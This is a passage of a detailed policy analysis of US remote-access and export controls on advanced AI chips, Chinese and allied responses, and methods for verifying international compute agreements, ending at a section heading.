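The limit allows about 757 H100s but only a few hundred of the newer chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Nvidia hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
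| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small cluster by current standards. At the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 757 H100s would need about 14 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. But the same chips could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours, in roughly five months. The threshold therefore makes it impractical to rent enough chips to train a frontier model without a license, but still allows someone to train a model comparable to a good one from 2024.

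Data centers count together toward the threshold if a network lets them share work and data as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading chips over linked sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is less clear whether an operator must add up the access it gives to unrelated Chinese customers. If it doesn't have to, ten such customers could each rent 700 H100s in the same building.

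The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose an operator in Malaysia imported its chips to serve local banks and now wants to rent them to a Chinese AI company. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a license even though no chip has moved.

Suppliers have to find out who will use the chips. They must obtain the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer. If the data center can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The checks extend to the customers' customers. A French company can also trigger the license requirement by renting the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or just by providing the Chinese company with a model.

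Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Applying for one by then isn't enough. BIS will decide case by case and has given no criteria, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to reach unauthorized users. Exporters don't need a license if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and they report the shipments every month.

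Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or picks the next video in an app. The rented chips must be used for nothing else, and a system that generates new text, images or video doesn't qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the introduction to the rule contradicts this exemption, because it gives operators who serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license.

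The exemption matters because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, both recommends videos and trains AI models. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites with Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If BIS accepts a customer's word about what the chips are used for, the rule might barely affect the largest user of rented computing power.

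The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips were never exported, so a Chinese company that loses access to chips in Johor could, for now, try to rent some in Virginia.

BIS may also lack the authority to regulate a rental service. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have granted this authority, which suggests BIS didn't think it already had it. The bill has not become law. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already applied to data centers where Chinese companies use more than half of the computing power, and it encourages violators to report themselves. This interpretation will surprise operators who relied on BIS's earlier advice, and some may challenge it in court.

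### Nvidia and Megaspeed

BIS was already drafting a remote-access rule in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. A scandal at Nvidia in November made further delay politically difficult.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. American authorities are criminally investigating it over suspected smuggling to China.

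Nobody has established the spying claim. The US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, according to a report in Chinese state media, Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had never given the woman confidential information, that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who was diverting chips.

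Huang had more trouble defending his earlier statements about smuggling. In November 2025 he had said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. But the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that June, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said he couldn't recall when he learned of this. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also told the senators he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

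Lawmakers who were suspicious of China came to suspect Nvidia, and then their own government. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted to know how Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had put national security at risk "and why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling action against smuggling. His department's Bureau of Industry and Security credits the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

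The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in GZERO Media that the administration wanted to calm the public without antagonizing China too much, because Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. If Bremmer is right, enforcement may weaken as the scandal fades. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule vigorously after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back.

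The case for the rule doesn't depend on the spying allegation, because Chinese companies were renting American chips openly, regardless of Huang's contact with Megaspeed.

### Three bills in the defense act

Like the Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal of 1987, the Nvidia affair gave Congress a company to be angry at while it was already negotiating a suitable bill. In Nvidia's case, this was the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate had already added three measures on chips to its version.

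For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H200. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the act would also give Congress a larger part in reviewing changes to the export rules, making it harder for a president to relax them alone. The White House added provisions against Chinese use of chips in overseas data centers.

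The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitor the inventory. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

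The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first ask allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales to China, and would then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version of the bill banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines they had already sold to China, but lawmakers have softened it to require American permission instead.

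Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree before all three measures could go into the final defense bill. Bloomberg's Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Scott agreed on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. A day later, Congress had not released the final text, and neither house had passed it.

A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove a milder measure from the same annual bill. The measure would have given American customers first claim on AI chips before companies could sell them to China. At the hearing, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies first.

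### Should China be kept behind, or kept dependent?

Like CoCom, the chip controls can be worthwhile even if they only delay the other side. The November rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training and running models that could help design weapons or carry out cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.

Some people who want to slow AI down support the controls because a large lead would let American companies slow down without China overtaking them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and for stricter chip controls to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible". Such a lead answers the usual objection to a pause, that China would not pause too. But it also gives China little reason to join one, because any agreed pause would preserve the American lead.

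Nvidia's main argument against strict controls is that the United States is better off if the whole world builds AI on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for those chips, and their purchases pay for Nvidia's research instead of Huawei's. Bremmer rejects the argument because China already depends on American chips and is still spending heavily to replace them. A second problem is that dependence gives Washington power over China only if Washington might cut off the supply, and that threat is what makes China want its own chips.

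Events in 2026 offer a partial test of whether selling chips freely would keep China dependent on them. When Trump allowed H200 sales, Beijing avoided the chips to develop its own industry, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV. Nvidia has since stopped selling them to China. Chinese companies wanted the chips much more than their government did. ChinaTalk, citing documents disclosed by the House of Representatives, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Southeast Asia, and that BIS returned the applications without a decision. Selling freely might have kept these companies dependent for some years, but it probably would not have changed the Chinese government's plans.

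The lost sales are real but harder to count. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, although it tells investors to expect no revenue from China. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Match Act could hurt it more than the other two bills hurt Nvidia. Some of the missing chip revenue is due to Beijing's decisions rather than American policy, because Beijing has turned down some of the chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell.

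### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Renting has probably given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling, though smuggling has received most of the attention. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented computing power Chinese companies could use for frontier models in November 2026 was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers a single year and the second covers everything rented at one time, but several years of smuggling at the 2024 rate would still not match the rentals.

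By this estimate, rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese computing power and a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third of the total, but a revision of the model nearly halved that figure seven months later. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative.

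The rented chips are easy to find. About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centers in Johor, so American officials could start there to check whether the November rule works. In early November, after officials expressed concern, the American company Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent.

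Smuggling and disguised rentals may grow once the large sites come under scrutiny. Megaspeed, for example, was once due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. If such a company rents the chips to a Chinese customer through another intermediary, the data center's records may show only a business in Singapore.

ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented computing power the rule stops would delay China by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping a fifth of it would gain the United States just over two months, and stopping all of it would gain less than a year. The six months in the article's title would require stopping somewhat more than half. These estimates are for delays in the growth of China's computing power, and Chinese models' capabilities would probably be delayed less.

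Those estimates depend on how many chips China can make for itself. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026. Huawei would fall short of Chinese demand even if it met that target, since ByteDance and Alibaba alone asked for almost twice as many H200s, which are more powerful.

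Controls on chipmaking tools are one reason for the shortage. The November rule may add to it, because many Chinese companies design their own chips but have them made abroad, and the rule removes some of the ways foreign factories could treat those chips as uncontrolled. The Financial Times, cited by ChinaTalk, reports that TSMC and Samsung have since begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and several phone makers. BIS will probably license most of the phone chips eventually, but it is slow to do so.

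### The gap between the models

Chinese models have not fallen further and further behind American ones, though one might expect them to if the controls worked perfectly. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In September, Bloomberg said that the gap had narrowed and that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI offered comparable models, often at a fraction of the price.

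This is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, because Chinese companies trained many of those models on American chips. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had sold to China legally. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips, which those companies could only rent or smuggle. If he is right, these models are evidence of how easily companies got around the controls rather than of how well China could do without American chips.

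American companies and officials offer distillation as another explanation for the small gap. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

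In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending nearly 300,000 user requests to Anthropic's model Claude and presenting the answers as Moonshot's own. The alleged practice is closer to secret reselling than to distillation, although Moonshot could also have used the answers for training. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and supports chip controls, so it has two reasons to make the accusation. China has called the recent American accusations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard.

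Distillation probably explains some, but not all, of the progress. Copying a model's answers makes it easier to catch up with that model than to overtake it, which fits the record of Chinese models trailing American ones by some months. But DeepSeek has also published training methods that American researchers take seriously, and nobody can copy those from a chatbot's answers.

Chip controls can't stop distillation or the theft of finished models, and may encourage both, since a company short of chips gains more from any method that saves computing power. But serving a copied model to millions of people still takes many chips, so the shortage may show up in slow or limited services before it shows up in test scores.

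### Chinese developers' accounts

People in the Chinese industry have said for years that the controls hurt. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes the Shanghai investor Bob Chen, who after the November rule called the combined effect of the chip restrictions and American measures against distillation a short-term "total lockdown". His online post about the "darkest hour" of Chinese AI models circulated widely and then disappeared.

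These accounts deserve some weight because they conflict with the official message that sanctions only make China stronger. But sounding desperate can bring investors and chip buyers government money. Jia Zijian, who runs an education company, told AFP that the effect on businesses like his was minimal, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the best chips. The controls thus seem to hurt the laboratories they target much more than the rest of the Chinese economy.

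The same people expect the restrictions to speed up the move to Chinese chips. Tencent and Alibaba executives have told investors that Chinese AI laboratories will have to rely on them more. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next main models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Chinese companies had mainly used domestic chips to run finished models, which is easier than training them. If the new models stay within a few months of the best American ones, the controls will have lost much of their force sooner than their supporters hoped.

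## How have China and other countries answered?

China has treated American chips as a security risk, pushed its companies toward domestic ones and restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers need. Countries that host data centers for both powers have mostly accepted American conditions because they can't get enough advanced chips elsewhere. European governments want computing services that Washington can't switch off, but these services will still run on American chips.

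All these governments cite security, and all have industries they want to help. The two motives lead to somewhat different rules. A government that fears a foreign state should be strictest about its army, ministries and power grid, and willing to buy from a friendly country. One that mainly wants to build an industry will protect whatever its companies can sell, and make exceptions when they can't supply enough.

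### The alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over alleged backdoors (hidden ways to enter or control a device from outside) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export rules, and the US government had agreed about two weeks earlier to let the company resume selling it. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited a call by American lawmakers to put tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

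Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that adding them would help hackers. The denial is plausible, because Nvidia would risk its business worldwide if anyone found a backdoor. But a buyer can't easily confirm it, because an H20 has tens of billions of transistors and Nvidia can update some of the software that controls it. Operators can limit the danger by keeping the chips off the internet and testing updates before installing them, though this wouldn't expose every hidden flaw.

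The location check in the lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act, doesn't need a kill switch. A chip only has to answer a coded message, and the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from the sender. A Chinese official could still object that the replies would help Washington map China's data centers. The check also puts the chip in regular contact with an American company, and a later law could order that company to do more than measure distance.

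In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. These devices were separate from Nvidia's chips, but they are unlikely to have reassured Chinese buyers. Washington wants to track chips because it suspects smuggling, but tracking gives China another reason to avoid American chips. If Chinese companies switch to Huawei, the United States will have fewer chips to track and will learn less about China's computing power.

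The summons probably had other motives too. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the United States sold China only its fourth-best chips and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to the Financial Times. Bloomberg reported that officials then discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government work. Officials may really have feared spying, since they focused on government work, but the timing suggests that they may also have been angry and wanted to help Huawei.

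### Keeping foreign chips out

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Remote shutdown should be at least as worrying in a finished data center as in a half-built one, so the cutoff suggests that Beijing was weighing that danger against the cost of replacing chips, or cared more about future orders for Chinese manufacturers.

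Beijing's response to the H200 seems to have more to do with protecting its domestic industry than with fear of backdoors. In April 2026 Lutnick told a Senate hearing that no Chinese company had yet bought one, because the government was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Lutnick had a reason to play down the effect of a sale his own government had approved. But ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy more than a million H200s for data centers in Southeast Asia, where a backdoor would be about as dangerous to them as in China. This suggests that two of China's largest technology companies were willing to trust the chips with their own work.

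Beijing may fear losing its supply of Nvidia chips more than it fears spying. Washington restricted the H100 in 2022, the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in April 2025, so any Chinese company that relied on Nvidia had reason to expect another cutoff. Testing a chip can at least partly rule out a backdoor, but only another supplier can protect a country from a cutoff. If a cutoff is the greater fear, China's industrial policy is also its security policy, and nobody can tell the two apart by looking at which companies benefit.

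Beijing's guidance has helped Chinese chipmakers gain market share, though Washington's bans also contributed. Chinese companies had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, The Straits Times reports, whereas Nvidia alone had more than 90% before the American controls tightened in 2023.

### Minerals as a counter-control

China's own export controls cover materials rather than chips, including gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use in specialized semiconductors, and rare earths, which go into magnets for motors and many weapons. Of the controlled materials, indium phosphide matters most directly to data centers, because manufacturers use it to make the lasers that send data between servers through optical fiber. AXT, a California company that makes indium phosphide wafers in China, has told investors that its sales depend on Chinese export permits.

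| Chinese control | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Licenses for indium phosphide | February 2025 | In force |
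| Licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

The suspended bans have not come back into force. On November 24, 2026, three days before the first suspension was due to end, China's Commerce Ministry extended it by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The ministry suspended only the second clause of its 2024 notice and kept the first, which bans sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters still need ordinary licenses, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing can therefore slow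 shipments without announcing a new ban.

These controls gave China leverage. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates cited by The Straits Times. After the rare-earth controls of April 2025, some foreign carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks and had to stop production, which helped push Washington to back down in that year's trade war. The October 2025 rules also covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Washington had long used the same method to control foreign products made with American technology.

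On April 7, 2026, China also issued regulations on supply-chain security that allow countermeasures against "discriminatory restrictions" by foreign governments. Hu Xinyue, an analyst in Singapore quoted by The Straits Times, calls the regulations an attempt to make retaliation look legitimate by giving it a basis in law. She expects China to use its strongest tools, such as rare earths, mainly for bargaining.

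So far she has been right. China's foreign ministry called the American remote-access rule of November 2026 "economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later, with the American rule in force, the same ministry extended the suspension of its mineral ban.

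Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Beijing wants to stop further chip controls by working with friendlier members of the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Reviving the mineral controls would wreck the trade truce and make that harder. The short extension also preserves the threat of those controls, because Beijing can let the suspension end in January without drafting anything new.

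Beijing's official reason for the controls is national security, and the ban on sales to American military users fits it. But the wider ban has come and gone with the trade truce, even though Americans' use of gallium hasn't changed, so it is mainly a bargaining tool. Using the ban also makes it a weaker tool. Producers can extract gallium while refining aluminum ore, and several countries did so until Chinese competition made it unprofitable. Some may start again if buyers fear another ban.

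### Host countries

Countries with large data center industries are much less able to retaliate. Under the November rule, American officials will consider a host country's export controls and its cooperation when they decide on chip licenses, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a lower ranking in the American export control system.

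Malaysia has the most to lose, since data centers accounted for 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). On November 12, a few days before the American rule came out, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced a law that would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and re-exported them. He also offered to confirm information for American authorities, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

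Power readings are a weak check on how many chips a site has. 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts before cooling. A site that declared that many but used only 12 megawatts might have shipped half of them away, or it might just have too few customers. A site could also replace missing chips with others and keep its power use the same. Officials would need to count the chips and compare serial numbers, but Johari did not say whether the law would provide for inspections.

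The disclosure rule will cover only chips that the United States controls, so a Malaysian data center could fill a hall with Huawei chips without declaring them. A government worried about foreign powers in its data centers would want to know about both, so the rule seems designed to satisfy Washington and protect Malaysia's chip supply. Johari's plan also addresses domestic electricity supply. Operators that reserve 100 megawatts and use 50 will pay for all 100, which should stop them from tying up electricity that others need.

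Malaysia will struggle to meet the American timetable. The ministry doesn't yet know who the data centers' Chinese customers are, partly because confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Some operators provide only the building and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, but data centers with large Chinese customers need an American license by mid-February. Malaysia has required a permit to move American AI chips out of the country since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

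Singapore, which Washington treats as a smuggling risk, has asked for "trusted access" for its own companies. Its ministries said they would not condone companies that used their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*. Singapore has also had trouble getting evidence about smuggling from an American company. It began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and asked for American help with server records. Digital minister Josephine Teo said the American server maker Supermicro had provided very little information, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

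Thailand's government was slower to show concern. A few days before the rule appeared, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said problems with American policy were unlikely to affect Thailand, according to UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口*. The country's central bank then described the rule as extra paperwork rather than a ban, according to UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片出口管制 泰國央行*. By November 26, however, the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia had paused AI server shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. A Thai vice minister promised action against companies that re-export chips and said the government would have to talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming", according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026).

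The pause also puts Indonesian investments at risk. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data center whose customer was a Shanghai AI company. At about 2.6 million TPP per rack, the purchase would be nearly seven times the new American threshold.

Brazil objects to unequal treatment more than to the security checks. The exemption for American-owned buyers doesn't help Brazilian companies, which have to wait for individual approval. ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, says this could create unequal competition, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). The government has set up a task force and may negotiate or contest the rule, though Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de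 chips* reports little alarm so far. Brazilian officials recognize that the United States controls most of the chip supply.

The exemption has a security rationale, because American courts can punish an American parent company more easily than a Brazilian one. It also gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google faster access to chips than their local competitors get. If BIS approves Brazilian companies quickly once they pass the same customer checks, security is probably the main purpose. Long delays for companies with no links to China would be better evidence of protectionism.

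### The Gulf bargain and Huawei's alternative

The Gulf states accepted American terms earlier and gained investment and access to advanced chips in return. The Emirati company G42 removed Huawei equipment and gave up Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. That November, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Each allocation is equivalent to about 120,000 H100s.

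Washington's fear of China explains most of these terms, but not the Emirates' agreement to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those they build at home. That term brings investment to America but does nothing to keep chips away from China. The Gulf governments want an industry that can outlast oil, and they seem to fear missing the AI boom more than they fear American control.

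Huawei offers such countries another supplier. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand older AI chips to possible customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. In Egypt, it opened a public cloud service with data centers in Cairo in 2024, so it can bid for government AI work there with infrastructure already in place. Egypt would risk less than the Emirates by choosing a Chinese supplier, because it has no chip allocation like G42's to lose.

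Huawei can't make enough advanced chips for China, so any large export order would leave Chinese laboratories with fewer. Host governments also worry about Washington's reaction. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement almost at once. Until Huawei can deliver chips in quantity, its offers will be more useful to countries for bargaining with the United States than for replacing American suppliers.

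### Europe's fear of being cut off

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, according to a 2025 estimate from Synergy Research Group. European officials fear that an American court could order one of these companies to hand over data stored in Europe, or that an American president could order one to stop serving a European customer.

The first fear comes mainly from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to the American government without French approval. He added that this had not happened.

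Supporters of sovereignty controls usually illustrate the second fear with the International Criminal Court. After President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The case still shows that American sanctions can cut off a senior official in Europe, but it isn't evidence that Washington would shut down a whole government's cloud services. Ukraine's experience is more worrying for an ally at war. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images bought by the American government.

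European law can have the same effect on others. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned refinery company in India, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An Indian official could reasonably conclude that any foreign cloud is a risk, whichever government has influence over it.

The European Commission set out its response in the *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to help the EU at least triple its data center capacity in five to seven years and to set common rules for governments that buy cloud services. Highly critical uses would get secure capacity based in the EU. The Commission also plans to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. For its own cloud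 purchases, it has started to rate suppliers on factors such as which country's law applies to them and where their hardware comes from.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to exclude high-risk foreign suppliers from critical sectors, which would mainly affect Chinese companies such as Huawei. Europe therefore distrusts both China and the United States, but treats their suppliers differently. The Commission would keep some Chinese equipment out altogether, while American companies could still supply most of the market.

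The focus on critical uses suggests that fear of a foreign state is a real motive. So does France's decision in December 2025 to qualify S3NS under SecNumCloud, its strict standard for sensitive data. S3NS is controlled by the French defense group Thales but runs its cloud on Google's technology, which a purely protectionist rule would have kept out. The gigafactories are closer to industrial policy, since their main purpose is to help Europeans train large models. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes a similar mix of motives in government AI programs elsewhere. Supporters of these programs want independence from big foreign companies, but also more competition and wider sharing of the economic gains.

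Under the European plans, governments may pay more for fewer services, because a separate European cloud can't spread its expenses over as many customers as Amazon can. Member states also disagree about how much sovereignty they want. Drafts of an EU-wide cloud security label included requirements similar to France's, but negotiators removed them in 2024 after several governments, including the Netherlands, objected. Even if the Commission builds all five gigafactories, they will have about 500,000 chips in total, less than half the number that ByteDance and Alibaba asked to buy for Southeast Asia alone.

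The other objection is that the chips will still be American. If Washington stopped exports, Europe's plans for new data centers would suffer immediately. Chips already installed would keep working, but would gradually become less useful without new software and spare parts. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was a warning to Europeans, since it would have put 17 of the EU's 27 members in its middle tier and limited the chips they could import.

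European ownership of a cloud company protects much better against an order to hand over data than against a chip embargo. Europe's best defense against an embargo is probably ASML, because American companies can't get their most advanced chips made without its machines. But withholding those machines would hurt Europe too, and the United States could respond by withholding the American parts used in them.

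## Could rivals check each other's data centers without exposing secrets?

Rivals could already count each other's declared AI chips and check that the chips stay where they should be, without learning much else. They can't yet reliably check what the chips compute unless the owner exposes models, data or code. Researchers have designed several ways to do this without that exposure and built prototypes of some, but nobody has shown that any would work against a government determined to cheat.

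An inspector can't tell by looking whether a rack of chips is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and the owner won't let a rival search the models and data inside. In the earlier example of two rivals considering a pact, inspectors who exposed secrets worth 1 raised the required chance of compliance to about 58%. If technical checks caught cheats just as often but exposed secrets worth 0.2, the required chance would fall to 25%.

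In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a verifier has to confirm both that declared work is what its owner claims and that no undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centers. They consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, so smaller users would not be checked.

### How often and how closely to look

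Suppose a country hides 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second (about the rated speed of an H100), and gets 40% of that speed in practice. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 290 \text{ days}.$$

An annual inspection could miss the run entirely, whereas an inspector who came every three months would visit at least three times during it. With 100,000 chips, the run would take only 29 days, so even quarterly visits would probably miss it. Larger clusters therefore need cameras or sensors that work between visits, though these clusters are also easier to find.

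The cheat could also use part of a declared site. If a data center has 100,000 chips and the verifier's estimate of their total work could be off by 10%, the cheat could hide the same 290-day run within that error. If the estimate could be off by only 1%, the cheat could hide fewer chips, and the run would take about eight years. Inspectors at large plutonium plants have the same difficulty.

The main methods of checking are at very different stages of development.

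| Method | What it shows | What it reveals | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | How many chips each owner received | Purchases and stocks | Usable now for new chips | Record-keeping, monitors at factories |
| Satellites and power meters | Large sites, rough level of activity | Size and electricity use | Usable now | Low |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present | Layout and equipment | Usable now | Inspectors' time |
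| Location verification | Roughly where a responding chip is | Approximate location | Early commercial use | Software and reference servers |
| Network and workload monitoring | Whether activity fits the declared work | Patterns of traffic or power use | Prototypes | Devices at every site |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared jobs are genuine | Models and data, unless the test site protects them | Research | A computing site both sides trust |
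| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Whether the chips obeyed a specific rule | Possibly only the answer | Years of development | New or modified chips, secure factories |

### Counting chips and finding buildings

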